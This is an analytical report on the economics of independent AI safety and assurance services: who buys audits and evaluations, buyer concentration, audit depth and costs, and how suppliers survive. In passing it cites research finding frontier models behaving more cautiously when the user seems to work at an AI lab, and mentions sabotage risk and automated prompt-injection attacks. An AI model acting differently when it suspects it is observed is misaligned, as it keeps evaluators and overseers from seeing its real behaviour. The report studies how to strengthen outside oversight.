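# The market for independent AI safety and assurance services: who buys, who pays and which firms can survive

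## What independent AI assurance is and who takes part in the market

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating whether an AI system deserves trust, and communicating the result to people who have to make decisions about the system. Partnership on AI's white paper *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines it similarly and identifies two kinds of provider: firms that sell the service, and independent researchers in universities and civil society. The market exists because the companies that build AI systems know far more about them than the people who use, insure or regulate them, and because outsiders have good reason to discount a company's account of its own product.

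ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on testing and certification terms, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides that thing, as when a developer runs safety tests on its own model. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in it, such as a prospective customer trying the model before signing a contract. A third-party assessment comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

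Under the standard's notes, a consultant whom the developer hires and controls is still doing first-party work, and a testing firm that acts for a purchaser and under its control is doing second-party work. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a developer can pay for a third-party assessment of itself, though the arrangement invites conflicts of interest.

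AI researchers often use the term more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that includes another department of the same company. For describing a market, a definition between this one and ISO's is more useful, with third-party assurance meaning evidence from an organisation that neither built the system nor is buying it. This includes a tester hired by a purchaser, whatever the ISO label, because the tester is selling an outside service.

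### What the customer receives

Most outside work on the leading models is evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can write working exploit code or how readily it deceives users. The customer receives scores and an interpretation of them. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that few looked at how the AI company itself manages risk.

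Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, produces a list of ways in which testers made the system fail. They try to get past its safeguards and combine small weaknesses into a large one, much as penetration testers do with computer networks. How much they find depends heavily on their skill.

In an organisational audit, the auditor checks a company against criteria set in advance by reading decision records and interviewing staff. The customer receives an opinion on whether the company does what it claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that such an audit matters more than a test of any one model, because a developer has many models at once, including internal research versions and special builds for particular customers. An accurate test can find no problems in the flagship product while a riskier model goes untested.

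Certification sums all this up in a mark that the holder can show to others. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes it as formal recognition that often follows an audit, and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong adds that only a third party can certify. In accreditation, an authorised body confirms that the assessor itself is competent and impartial. Britain's authorised body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that certificates of competence in AI assurance already exist, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

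Monitoring and filtering software differs from other assurance services because the customer receives a working tool rather than a judgement. Monitoring software logs a system's behaviour and raises an alert when something changes, while a filter blocks certain inputs or outputs. Strictly speaking, a filter is a safeguard, and it contributes to assurance only if its records give evidence to somebody outside the company. Such software addresses a weakness of written reports, which go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes a model's instructions or gives it new tools. A supplier can also charge for software every month, which is harder to do with a report.

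Customers cannot reliably tell from a service's name which of these they are getting. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a mostly retrospective check on outcomes, and "assurance" for work that covers a system's whole life, examines process as well as outcomes, and aims at improvement. Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for something about as broad as Kim and colleagues' "assurance".

### Four roles in one transaction

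Every piece of assurance work involves an assessed company, a payer, an assessor and at least one relying party, meaning someone who acts on the report without having ordered it. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose AI model to draft discharge letters. The model's developer has commissioned an outside evaluator to test the model and has published a summary. The developer is both the assessed company and the payer, the evaluator is the assessor, and the hospital is a relying party. The hospital did not choose the tests, has no contract with the evaluator and may see only a redacted version of the findings. It mainly wants to know whether the model will invent a drug dose, but the evaluator may have spent its time testing for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

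The hospital also will not run quite the system that the evaluator tested, because its software vendor will add instructions, a link to patient records and perhaps some filters. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one component as a finding about the whole.

So the hospital might commission a second assessment, this time of its own installation. The hospital would then be both the payer and, because it runs the system, the assessed company, while its insurer would be a relying party. The developer's report would still be useful. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model, and they also want separate assessments of high-risk deployments. If they are right, one model can lead to two quite different assurance sales, to customers with very different budgets.

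Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a current case at the developer's end of the market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR is the assessor, and specifically an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works with internal systems and staff while models are still in development. The relying parties are whoever reads the results. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

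### Who the customers are

Frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are among the best available, are the most visible customers, but there are only a handful of them. Deployers, which use AI in their own work, and software companies that build it into products form a much larger group. Kim and colleagues tried their assurance method on two systems of this kind, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency.

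Governments, insurers and investors also want assurance about other organisations before they choose a supplier, price a policy or invest. They do not always pay for it. For example, an insurer can require an applicant to hire an auditor as a condition of cover.

Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in the fact that businesses and agencies could share one independent assessment of a frontier model instead of each examining the model alone. This is efficient for the economy, but it means the supplier is paid only once for an assessment that thousands read.

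Demand for AI assurance is what economists call derived demand, meaning that people want the service only because they want something else, in this case AI. The UK government's growth forecast for the assurance sector depends on Britain removing barriers to AI adoption. But demand for assurance need not rise in proportion to AI use. How much a frontier developer buys depends largely on how many models it trains and how often it changes them, and a model with a billion users does not need a thousand times as much testing as one with a million. Demand from deployers can grow with the number of installations, because each hospital or bank sets up its system differently.

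### Why quality is hard to sell

The buyer of an assurance report may never learn whether it was any good. Economists call such products credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts them with goods that people can inspect before buying, such as clothes, and goods whose quality they learn by consuming them, such as wine. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), gives the classic example of a car mechanic, who knows better than the customer what the car needs and can exploit that knowledge.

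AI evaluation is an extreme case. If an evaluator finds no sign that a model can help with a novel cyberattack, the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have lacked the skill to draw it out, and the report would read the same either way. Even a competent tester can go wrong without knowing it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American, September 2026) describes work by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be, answering more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, so a tester is less likely to notice.

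*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can prevent trade. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should be sold. But only the seller knows *x*. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so nobody buys at any price.

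The same arithmetic applies to evaluation reports. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $400,000 to produce and is worth $500,000 to the buyer, while a superficial one costs $100,000 and is worth nothing. If buyers cannot tell them apart and believe half of all reports are superficial, they will pay at most $250,000 for any report. The careful firm then loses at least $150,000 on each job and leaves the market, so the average quality of reports falls.

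Real markets usually escape total collapse, and Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the institutions that help. A guarantee is hard for an evaluator to give because no one can promise that a model will never cause harm. Brand names help firms that are already well known, which puts new specialists at a disadvantage. Shared standards could also help, but they are mostly missing. The UK government calls the quality of assurance services on the British market "currently unclear" and judged the market too immature for accreditation to deliver its full benefits. Krywko found that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit. Auditors also disagree on what they need to see. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

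*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information about AI systems changes how people use them. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing only each system's accuracy score helped people avoid the bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in their number, but it did not make people delegate more often. Even participants with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

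This is decent evidence that users benefit from information about quality, but weaker evidence for the common sales pitch that assurance speeds up AI adoption. Participants in the experiment also had an easier task than users in the market, because they did not have to judge competing assessors before using the scores.

### How much work is in "an audit"

A common scale for audit depth would remove some of the guesswork. Brundage and colleagues propose one with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but largely rely on the company being honest. Audits at the upper two are meant to catch deliberate deception.

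| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What can still slip through | Rough cost | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
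| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; safety documents; incident history; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
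| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR now has employee-like access, which goes well beyond AAL-1, though an audit's level also depends on how long the auditors stay and what they verify.

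Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures. Several of these authors also work at organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research. An assurance level describes the access and effort that went into an audit, but not how well the auditor used them, so a buyer choosing between two AAL-2 firms still faces some of Akerlof's problem.

Even so, the spread in price matters a lot to firms that depend on this work. Ten AAL-1 engagements would bring in $3 million to $6 million, shared among all the suppliers, while ten at AAL-3 would bring in tens of millions every year. A developer that promises only to hire "an independent auditor" could mean either level.

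## How a small number of frontier developers limits demand

The pessimistic view of selling safety work to frontier developers can be set out in four steps:

1. Only a few companies build frontier models.
2. Each of them can do much of the assessment work itself.
3. Each decides what an outside assessor may see.
4. A supplier that sells only to these companies therefore gets few contracts, has little say over the price, and can lose a large part of its income when one client leaves.

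All of this is plausible. How much it hurts suppliers depends on how many buyers there really are and how many each supplier needs.

### How few buyers there are

An oligopsony is a market with few buyers, each large enough to influence price and terms. Frontier developers may be oligopsonists when they buy evaluations. They are already oligopolists, meaning one of only a few sellers, when they sell models to hospitals and banks, but that doesn't guarantee them power over their suppliers. Their office landlords, for example, could rent to other tenants. A developer has buying power over an evaluator only to the extent that the evaluator has few other customers.

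The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Because shares are squared, the largest firm contributes more than half of that total. A monopoly gives 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

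Published market shares for AI differ a good deal, partly because they describe different markets. *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, covers what companies spend on models through an API, which lets a customer's own software call a model. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by a16z, another venture capital firm, covers spending on models by very large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z polled 100 executives and asked them for a 2026 forecast. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts how many business customers of the payments company Ramp pay each developer any amount.

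| Source | What the percentages are shares of | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Companies' API spending on models | 55 | 31 | 9 | – |
| Menlo Ventures, a year earlier | Companies' API spending on models | 40 | 27 | 21 | – |
| The Decoder, executives' forecast for 2026 | Very large companies' spending on models | 18 | 53 | 18 | – |
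| Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp's business customers | 44.8 | 40.6 | – | 6.3 |

Menlo's 2026 shares for the three leaders give an HHI of 4,067, and the remaining 5% of the market could add at most 25 points. The shares from a year earlier put the index between 2,770 and about 2,910, so it rose by more than 1,100 points. For comparison, US competition authorities presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to increase market power if it adds more than 100 points.

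Menlo and a16z disagree about which developer leads the market. Menlo, which has a stake in Anthropic, gives Anthropic 55%, while a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, gives OpenAI about 56%. Their surveys also differ in method, since a16z asked larger companies, asked them earlier, and did not limit the question to APIs. Even so, both surveys put the market far above the HHI threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The executives' forecast in the a16z survey gives an HHI of at least 3,457.

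The Ramp data can't be used to calculate an HHI because the shares overlap. The three developers' percentages add up to about 92, but only 56.8% of Ramp's customers pay for AI, so many must pay more than one developer. The ranking can also change with the sales channel. On November 30, 2026, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's (EconoTimes, *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*, 2026).

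All these figures measure model sales or adoption, and measuring computing power would give a different picture. Kharazian says SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has an "immense compute advantage", but only 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid it in October.

Evaluators sell into yet another market, the one for outside safety work. A developer with 9% of model sales could order as many evaluations as one with 55% if it trains as many models. If six developers bought equal amounts of safety work, the HHI would be 1,667, and with nine it would be 1,111. Their purchases are surely unequal, which would raise the HHI, but it could still be well below the figure for model sales.

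The number of frontier developers depends on how one defines the frontier. Brundage and colleagues include general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should audit advanced AI, assumed six firms, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta make five, and including the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba would make nine. The list is debatable, but a supplier that sells only to frontier developers will have fewer than fifty potential customers.

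### What the developers control

A frontier developer already has the model, the computers and people who understand both, so an outside supplier has to offer something that the in-house team or a free source cannot. Developers can also recruit outside experts. In June 2026 Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, a safety and security startup that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta let them go four months later. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", and the company attributed this to clashing work styles.

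The episode shows that one developer can remove people from the pool that serves its rivals by offering them jobs. It also shows that bringing a safety team in-house does not always produce one that works, which is a reason to leave such teams independent. But this is a single case, and the account of the failure is Meta's own, so the episode supports little beyond these two points.

Developers' greatest power is their control over access. An AI evaluator can buy ordinary use of a public model, much as a crash-testing organisation can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. Academics and hobbyists can buy the same access, so it is hard to charge much for this work. The more valuable assessments need unreleased models, internal documents or interviews with staff, which only the developer can provide.

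When developers do give outside assessors access, Brundage and colleagues write, they usually do it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Assessors depend on their customers for access above all, so one that loses a developer's cooperation loses both the payment and the means of producing the report.

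This also makes it hard to move work from one client to another. Suppose an evaluator spends a year building tools that run inside one developer's systems. Those tools may be of little use elsewhere, and the developer knows it. When the contract is up for renewal, the developer can offer a price that covers the evaluator's running costs but not the cost of building the tools, and the evaluator is still better off accepting than walking away. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Multi-year contracts would help, as would tools that work with any developer's models.

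Bargaining power depends on how easily each side could do without the other, so developers do not always have the advantage. A developer with a capable in-house team and five interested suppliers can do without any one supplier. But if only two firms in the world can test a model for some dangerous ability, and a developer needs the result before a launch next month, those firms can charge a high price.

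### How many clients a supplier needs

A small model shows how these factors combine. Let *V* be what outside work is worth to a developer over its best alternative, which might be in-house testing, free help from a government institute, or doing nothing. Let *C* be what it costs the supplier to serve one client. The two sides together gain *V* − *C* from making a deal, and they have to divide that gain. If the supplier gets a share *b* of it, where *b* is between 0 and 1, the price is

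*C* + *b*(*V* − *C*).

The supplier spends *C* on the job, which leaves it with *b*(*V* − *C*) from each client. It also has a fixed cost *F*, meaning the research, software, security and management it must pay for however many clients it has. With *n* similar clients it survives if

*n* × *b* × (*V* − *C*) ≥ *F*.

When a supplier has only a few clients, its survival can depend on the prices it negotiates. In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars a year, a supplier has six clients and a fixed cost of 6. Its work is worth 5 to each client and costs 2 to deliver, so each deal creates a gain of 3. If the supplier gets 30% of that gain, the price is 2.9 and the six clients together contribute 5.4 toward the fixed cost, which is too little to keep the firm in business. If it gets half, the price is 3.5 and the clients contribute 9, leaving a profit of 3.

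With the same invented numbers, this is what happens as clients leave:

| Clients | Share of the gain needed to break even | Result if the supplier gets 30% | Result if the supplier gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | −0.6 | +3.0 |
| 5 | 40% | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 50% | −2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 100% | −4.2 | −3.0 |

Losing one of its six clients cuts the stronger firm's revenue by a sixth but its profit by half. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the cost of serving the client ends as soon as the client leaves. If the staff who served it stay on the payroll for the rest of the year, revenue falls from 21 to 17.5 while costs remain at 18, turning a profit of 3 into a loss of 0.5. The firm could lay them off at once, but it sells their scarce expertise and will need them if it finds a replacement client.

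The value of the work matters as much as the number of clients. If developers' own testing improves and *V* falls from 5 to 4, the gain from each deal drops to 2. Six clients paying on the better terms then contribute exactly 6, which leaves no profit even though no client has left. A legal duty to hire an outsider would have the opposite effect, because developers could no longer do without one.

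The number *n* is the number of clients one supplier has, which may be much smaller than the number of developers. In this example, six developers create a total gain of 18. That would cover the fixed costs of three suppliers if suppliers captured all of it, but only one if they split it evenly with developers. There would be room for more suppliers if developers bought different services from different firms. Under this model, though, a competitive market in frontier evaluation may be hard to sustain, because competition among suppliers lowers *b* and leaves each supplier with a smaller *n*.

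A supplier can address this problem by keeping *F* small, for instance by staying at a dozen people and borrowing computing power from its clients, or by finding many more customers. If each deployer offered a gain of only $100,000 and the supplier got half, it would need 120 of them to cover the same fixed cost of $6 million. Winning that many clients would take a lot of sales work, but the supplier could absorb the loss of one more easily than a firm with six clients, which might not survive it.

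### What happened to Scale AI

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, sells to rival laboratories. It organises people to write, sort and rate the examples that developers use to train models. It mostly does not sell assurance, but like an evaluator, it serves a small group of competitors and learns confidential information about them, because the tasks a developer sends out suggest what the developer wants its next model to do.

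In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which valued the company at $29 billion (新浪财经, *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官*, 2026). The shares give Meta no formal control, but Scale's co-founder and former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, is now both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. A rival laboratory deciding whether to send Scale its training plans would probably care more about Wang's two jobs than about Meta's lack of voting rights.

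Scale has since moved towards other customers. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive, which Dina (2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*) described as a sign that it was turning to enterprise AI. In early December it laid off dozens of people from the team that serves frontier laboratories (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Scale said that it was still investing in that business and was restructuring it to suit what laboratories and enterprise customers now need. 新浪财经 lists four Scale customers: the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Defense and Meta. Only Meta is a frontier developer.

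Meta's stake gave its competitors a strong reason to look elsewhere. The later layoffs are consistent with competitors leaving, but we cannot tell from them how many did. The layoffs came more than a year after the investment, and developers may simply need different kinds of training data than they used to. Faisal also still names OpenAI and Google among the laboratories that the team helps.

The case is more useful as a warning about how quickly a supplier's position can change through no fault in its work. If one of the six clients in the invented example above bought half the firm and the other five left, the remaining client would contribute 1.5 towards a fixed cost of 6. An evaluator would be in a worse position than Scale, because its reports are valuable only if readers believe it is independent. Part-ownership by one developer could drive away the others and make reports on that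 developer less believable.

Scale could also look for customers elsewhere, because hospitals, accountants and armies can all use well-organised data. An evaluator that specialises in whether an unreleased model would sabotage its developer's research has far fewer potential customers. To survive a shock of this kind, a supplier probably needs to have other customers before it happens.

### Reasons to expect more demand

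The most obvious objection is that these few buyers are extremely rich. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spend $177 billion a year on using AI and that frontier laboratories collect 69% of it, up from 50% in 2025. 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on Menlo's report, estimates spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year. If nine developers each bought $5 million of outside auditing a year, within the range Brundage and colleagues suggest for their second-highest level of assurance, the total would be $45 million, less than 0.05% of spending on model development.

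So developers' budgets do not limit demand. A developer that wanted ten times as much outside work could easily pay for it. But a rich buyer pays more only if it wants more or has to pay more. In the model above, a developer's wealth matters only through *V*, the value it places on outside work over the alternative. Wealth makes a large market possible, but it also improves the alternative, because a rich developer can fund a large internal safety team and so easily replace its outside suppliers.

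A better objection is that developers might compete on trust, since one with a credible outside assessment might win contracts from one without. A tenth of one percent of corporate AI spending is about $177 million a year, which would pay for many audits. Developers can also lose market share quickly, as Google did when its share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in one year. Once every leading developer had an outside assessment, it would no longer be an advantage, but the first to drop it would look bad, so suppliers would keep the work.

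There is little sign that customers choose models based on outside evidence of safety. Menlo Ventures sums up its findings as "money follows capability", and its partner Deedy Das told a newspaper much the same, that the most capable models get the great majority of corporate spending. In Kharazian's payment data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Hospitals and public agencies would probably care more about outside evidence, but most of this money comes from elsewhere. Finance may be the exception among the large spenders, since banks are used to asking for audits.

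An honest assessor may also find something embarrassing. That risk lowers *V* for a developer that suspects it would do badly, and perhaps for one that does not know how it would do. Competition on trust therefore works best if customers notice when a developer avoids assessment and find it suspicious. At present, customers seem to look mainly at what the models can do and what they cost.

Finally, there are developers other than the American leaders. Many are Chinese companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Open models like these rose from 11% to 19% of US companies' AI use in a year, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because they are so cheap, at an average of $0.13 per million tokens compared with $0.70 for closed models. Chinese developers take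 89% of the spending on open models, or about 3.6% of US companies' total spending on models.

This adds customers but not much purchasing power. The open part of the market is also about as concentrated as the whole. Moonshot's Kimi has 61% of it, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%, which gives an HHI of about 4,125. These are shares of American spending, and a developer with small American sales may earn a good deal at home. But a supplier serving both American and Chinese laboratories would have to persuade each side that its secrets were safe, which seems at least as hard as serving a company half-owned by Meta.

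Open weights help suppliers in one way, because anyone can download the model and examine it, including its internals, without asking the developer. The developer loses much of its control over access, although its training records and internal decisions stay private. Others can also order an assessment, such as a bank that plans to run the model on its own computers. These users might pay for assurance, even though the developers of open models may never pay for much of it. Stein and colleagues recommend that evaluators develop their methods on open models and then apply them to closed ones. This may be the cheapest way for a new supplier with no contracts at the big laboratories to show what it can do.

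### When governments do the auditing

Concentration may also affect whether private firms get the work. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one, for large online platforms, in the European Union. The American cases included aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. They rated each regime on market concentration and "criticality", which combines possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They compared these ratings with how much of the auditing public bodies do themselves.

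Public bodies have done more of the assurance work in critical and concentrated industries. In aviation, they help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly checks the auditors. Volume explains much of the difference. A government agency can examine each product when a few companies make a few complicated ones, but not when thousands of companies release devices every year, so private firms do the work instead. Frontier AI, with few developers and high potential stakes, looks more like aviation.

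This pattern comes from a small set of cases, and Stein and colleagues say they did not establish cause or measure how well the audits work. It is not enough to conclude that an industry with few firms always ends up with government auditors. Criticality appeared to matter more than concentration. The HHI they use for US medical equipment makers is only 191, which is far from concentrated, yet the Food and Drug Administration assesses products directly and, by their count, has about 1,200 people doing it. The concentration ratings are also rough, since electric power is rated "medium" with an HHI of 211 and radio equipment is rated "low" with 557.

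Stein and colleagues' recommendation for AI would nevertheless take away some of private evaluators' most distinctive work. They want public bodies directly involved in model tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's internals or sensitive information. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and standardised tests from outside the model to a private market under public supervision. They estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff to do its part in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

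Private specialists could still earn money from the sensitive tests, because Stein and colleagues would let governments appoint outside auditors to do them. The auditors would then depend on one large buyer, the government, but the developer under examination would not choose its examiner. Growth in the number of developers and models would help private firms by giving them more potential clients and making it harder for a public agency to do all the testing itself.

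## What developers do themselves, get free or buy

How much a frontier developer will pay for outside work depends on its alternatives. Often it would otherwise do the work itself or get it free from a government institute or a charity, and occasionally it can buy the supplier.

Economists call the choice between doing a job and paying someone else to do it "make or buy". A company tends to do work itself when the work needs secret information, recurs often and has to fit closely with its systems. It tends to buy when outsiders have scarce skills or can spread their costs over many clients. A hospital, for example, employs its own nurses because it needs them every day and they know the wards, but it pays an outside firm to service its scanners because a scanner engineer on staff would have little to do for most of the year.

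A supplier can spread its costs less widely among frontier developers than among other customers because there are so few frontier developers. If a set of tests costs $2 million to build, a developer that builds it alone pays the full amount. A supplier with five developers as clients could recover the cost by charging each of them $400,000, while a supplier with 500 deployers as clients would need only $4,000 from each.

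### Five kinds of safety work

| Task | Reasons to do it in-house | Reasons to go outside | Likely result at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine model testing | Secret models; constant repetition | Few | In-house |
| Safeguard software | Must run inside the developer's own service | A specialist can sell one product to many companies | Mostly in-house |
| Biological and cyber risk testing | Needs unreleased models | Scarce experts; classified knowledge; occasional need | Mixed, with much free help from governments |
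| Interpretability tools | Needs the model's internals | One method can work on many models | Mostly in-house, with some specialists |
| Verification of public claims | None that would satisfy a sceptic | Readers discount the developer's word | Outside or not at all |

Developers test models repeatedly, often in versions that few outsiders are allowed to see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual two-stage process in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Internal teams first check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

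Developers are also automating this work. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built to harden its GPT-5.6 model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. An outside firm selling routine attacks of this kind to OpenAI would have to beat a tool that OpenAI already owns and can run at any time.

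Safeguard software has to keep up with a developer's traffic and change when the model does, so developers have good reason to write their own. But Virtue AI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that frontier developers sometimes hire outside security firms. Deployers are still better customers for outside suppliers, since few have the staff to build filters.

The ordinary business case for buying outside help is strongest in biological and cyber testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers most commonly supplement their own teams with outside specialist knowledge, because this saves them from keeping a large permanent staff for every possible risk. A developer may need an expert on dangerous pathogens intensively for a month and then hardly at all. Some of the knowledge is also classified, so even a very rich company can't get it simply by hiring.

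Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, is harder to classify. It needs the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but a specialist can develop a method on open models and then apply it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the interpretability company Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. So a developer with many researchers of its own still saw some use in an outside specialist. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI would buy interpretability tools for everyday use, because the programme is a pilot of independent assessment.

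A developer with enough money and time could in principle hire the people and build the tools for all of this, but it could not independently verify its own public claims. If it announces that its new model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, readers cannot tell from the announcement alone whether that is true, because a dishonest developer would say the same thing even if it were false. Better internal tests do not solve the problem, because readers still have only the developer's word for the results.

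An example with invented numbers shows what an outside assessor adds. Suppose a reader thinks such claims are true 80% of the time, and developers make them whether or not they are true. Hearing a claim therefore leaves the reader 80% confident that it is true. Suppose also that the assessor confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 claims, it confirms 72 true ones and 4 false ones, so the reader can be about 95% confident in a confirmed claim. If the assessor confirms everything because it fears losing the contract, the reader's confidence stays at 80% and the developer has paid for an assessment that adds no credibility.

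In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators confirm whether a company has slowed its AI development. Rivals would be unlikely to take the company's own word for it. But the work could be expensive. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, and that it cannot audit any role it lacks.

Developers won't necessarily pay for verification, because they can leave a claim unverified, and mostly they have. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies choose. That is overstated, because governments test models too, but the public sees little of what they find. Outside pressure can change a developer's choice. *White House says AI labs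 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised the White House that by 31 December each will form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor. The promises are voluntary, but they make internal monitoring and external auditing separate jobs.

### What developers say they want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work by repeating tests, examining their design or reviewing the reasoning from results to conclusions. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. For robustness, outsiders use their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with extra expertise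 or staff.

Supplementation is the most ordinary of these sales. The developer needs a job done and can keep the results to itself. The supplier's independence hardly matters, so the developer can hire employees to do the work instead. Suppliers could also lose some robustness work to a developer's own staff, because the Forum accepts that staff can do it if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Confirmation is closest to verification, but only if somebody outside the company sees the result.

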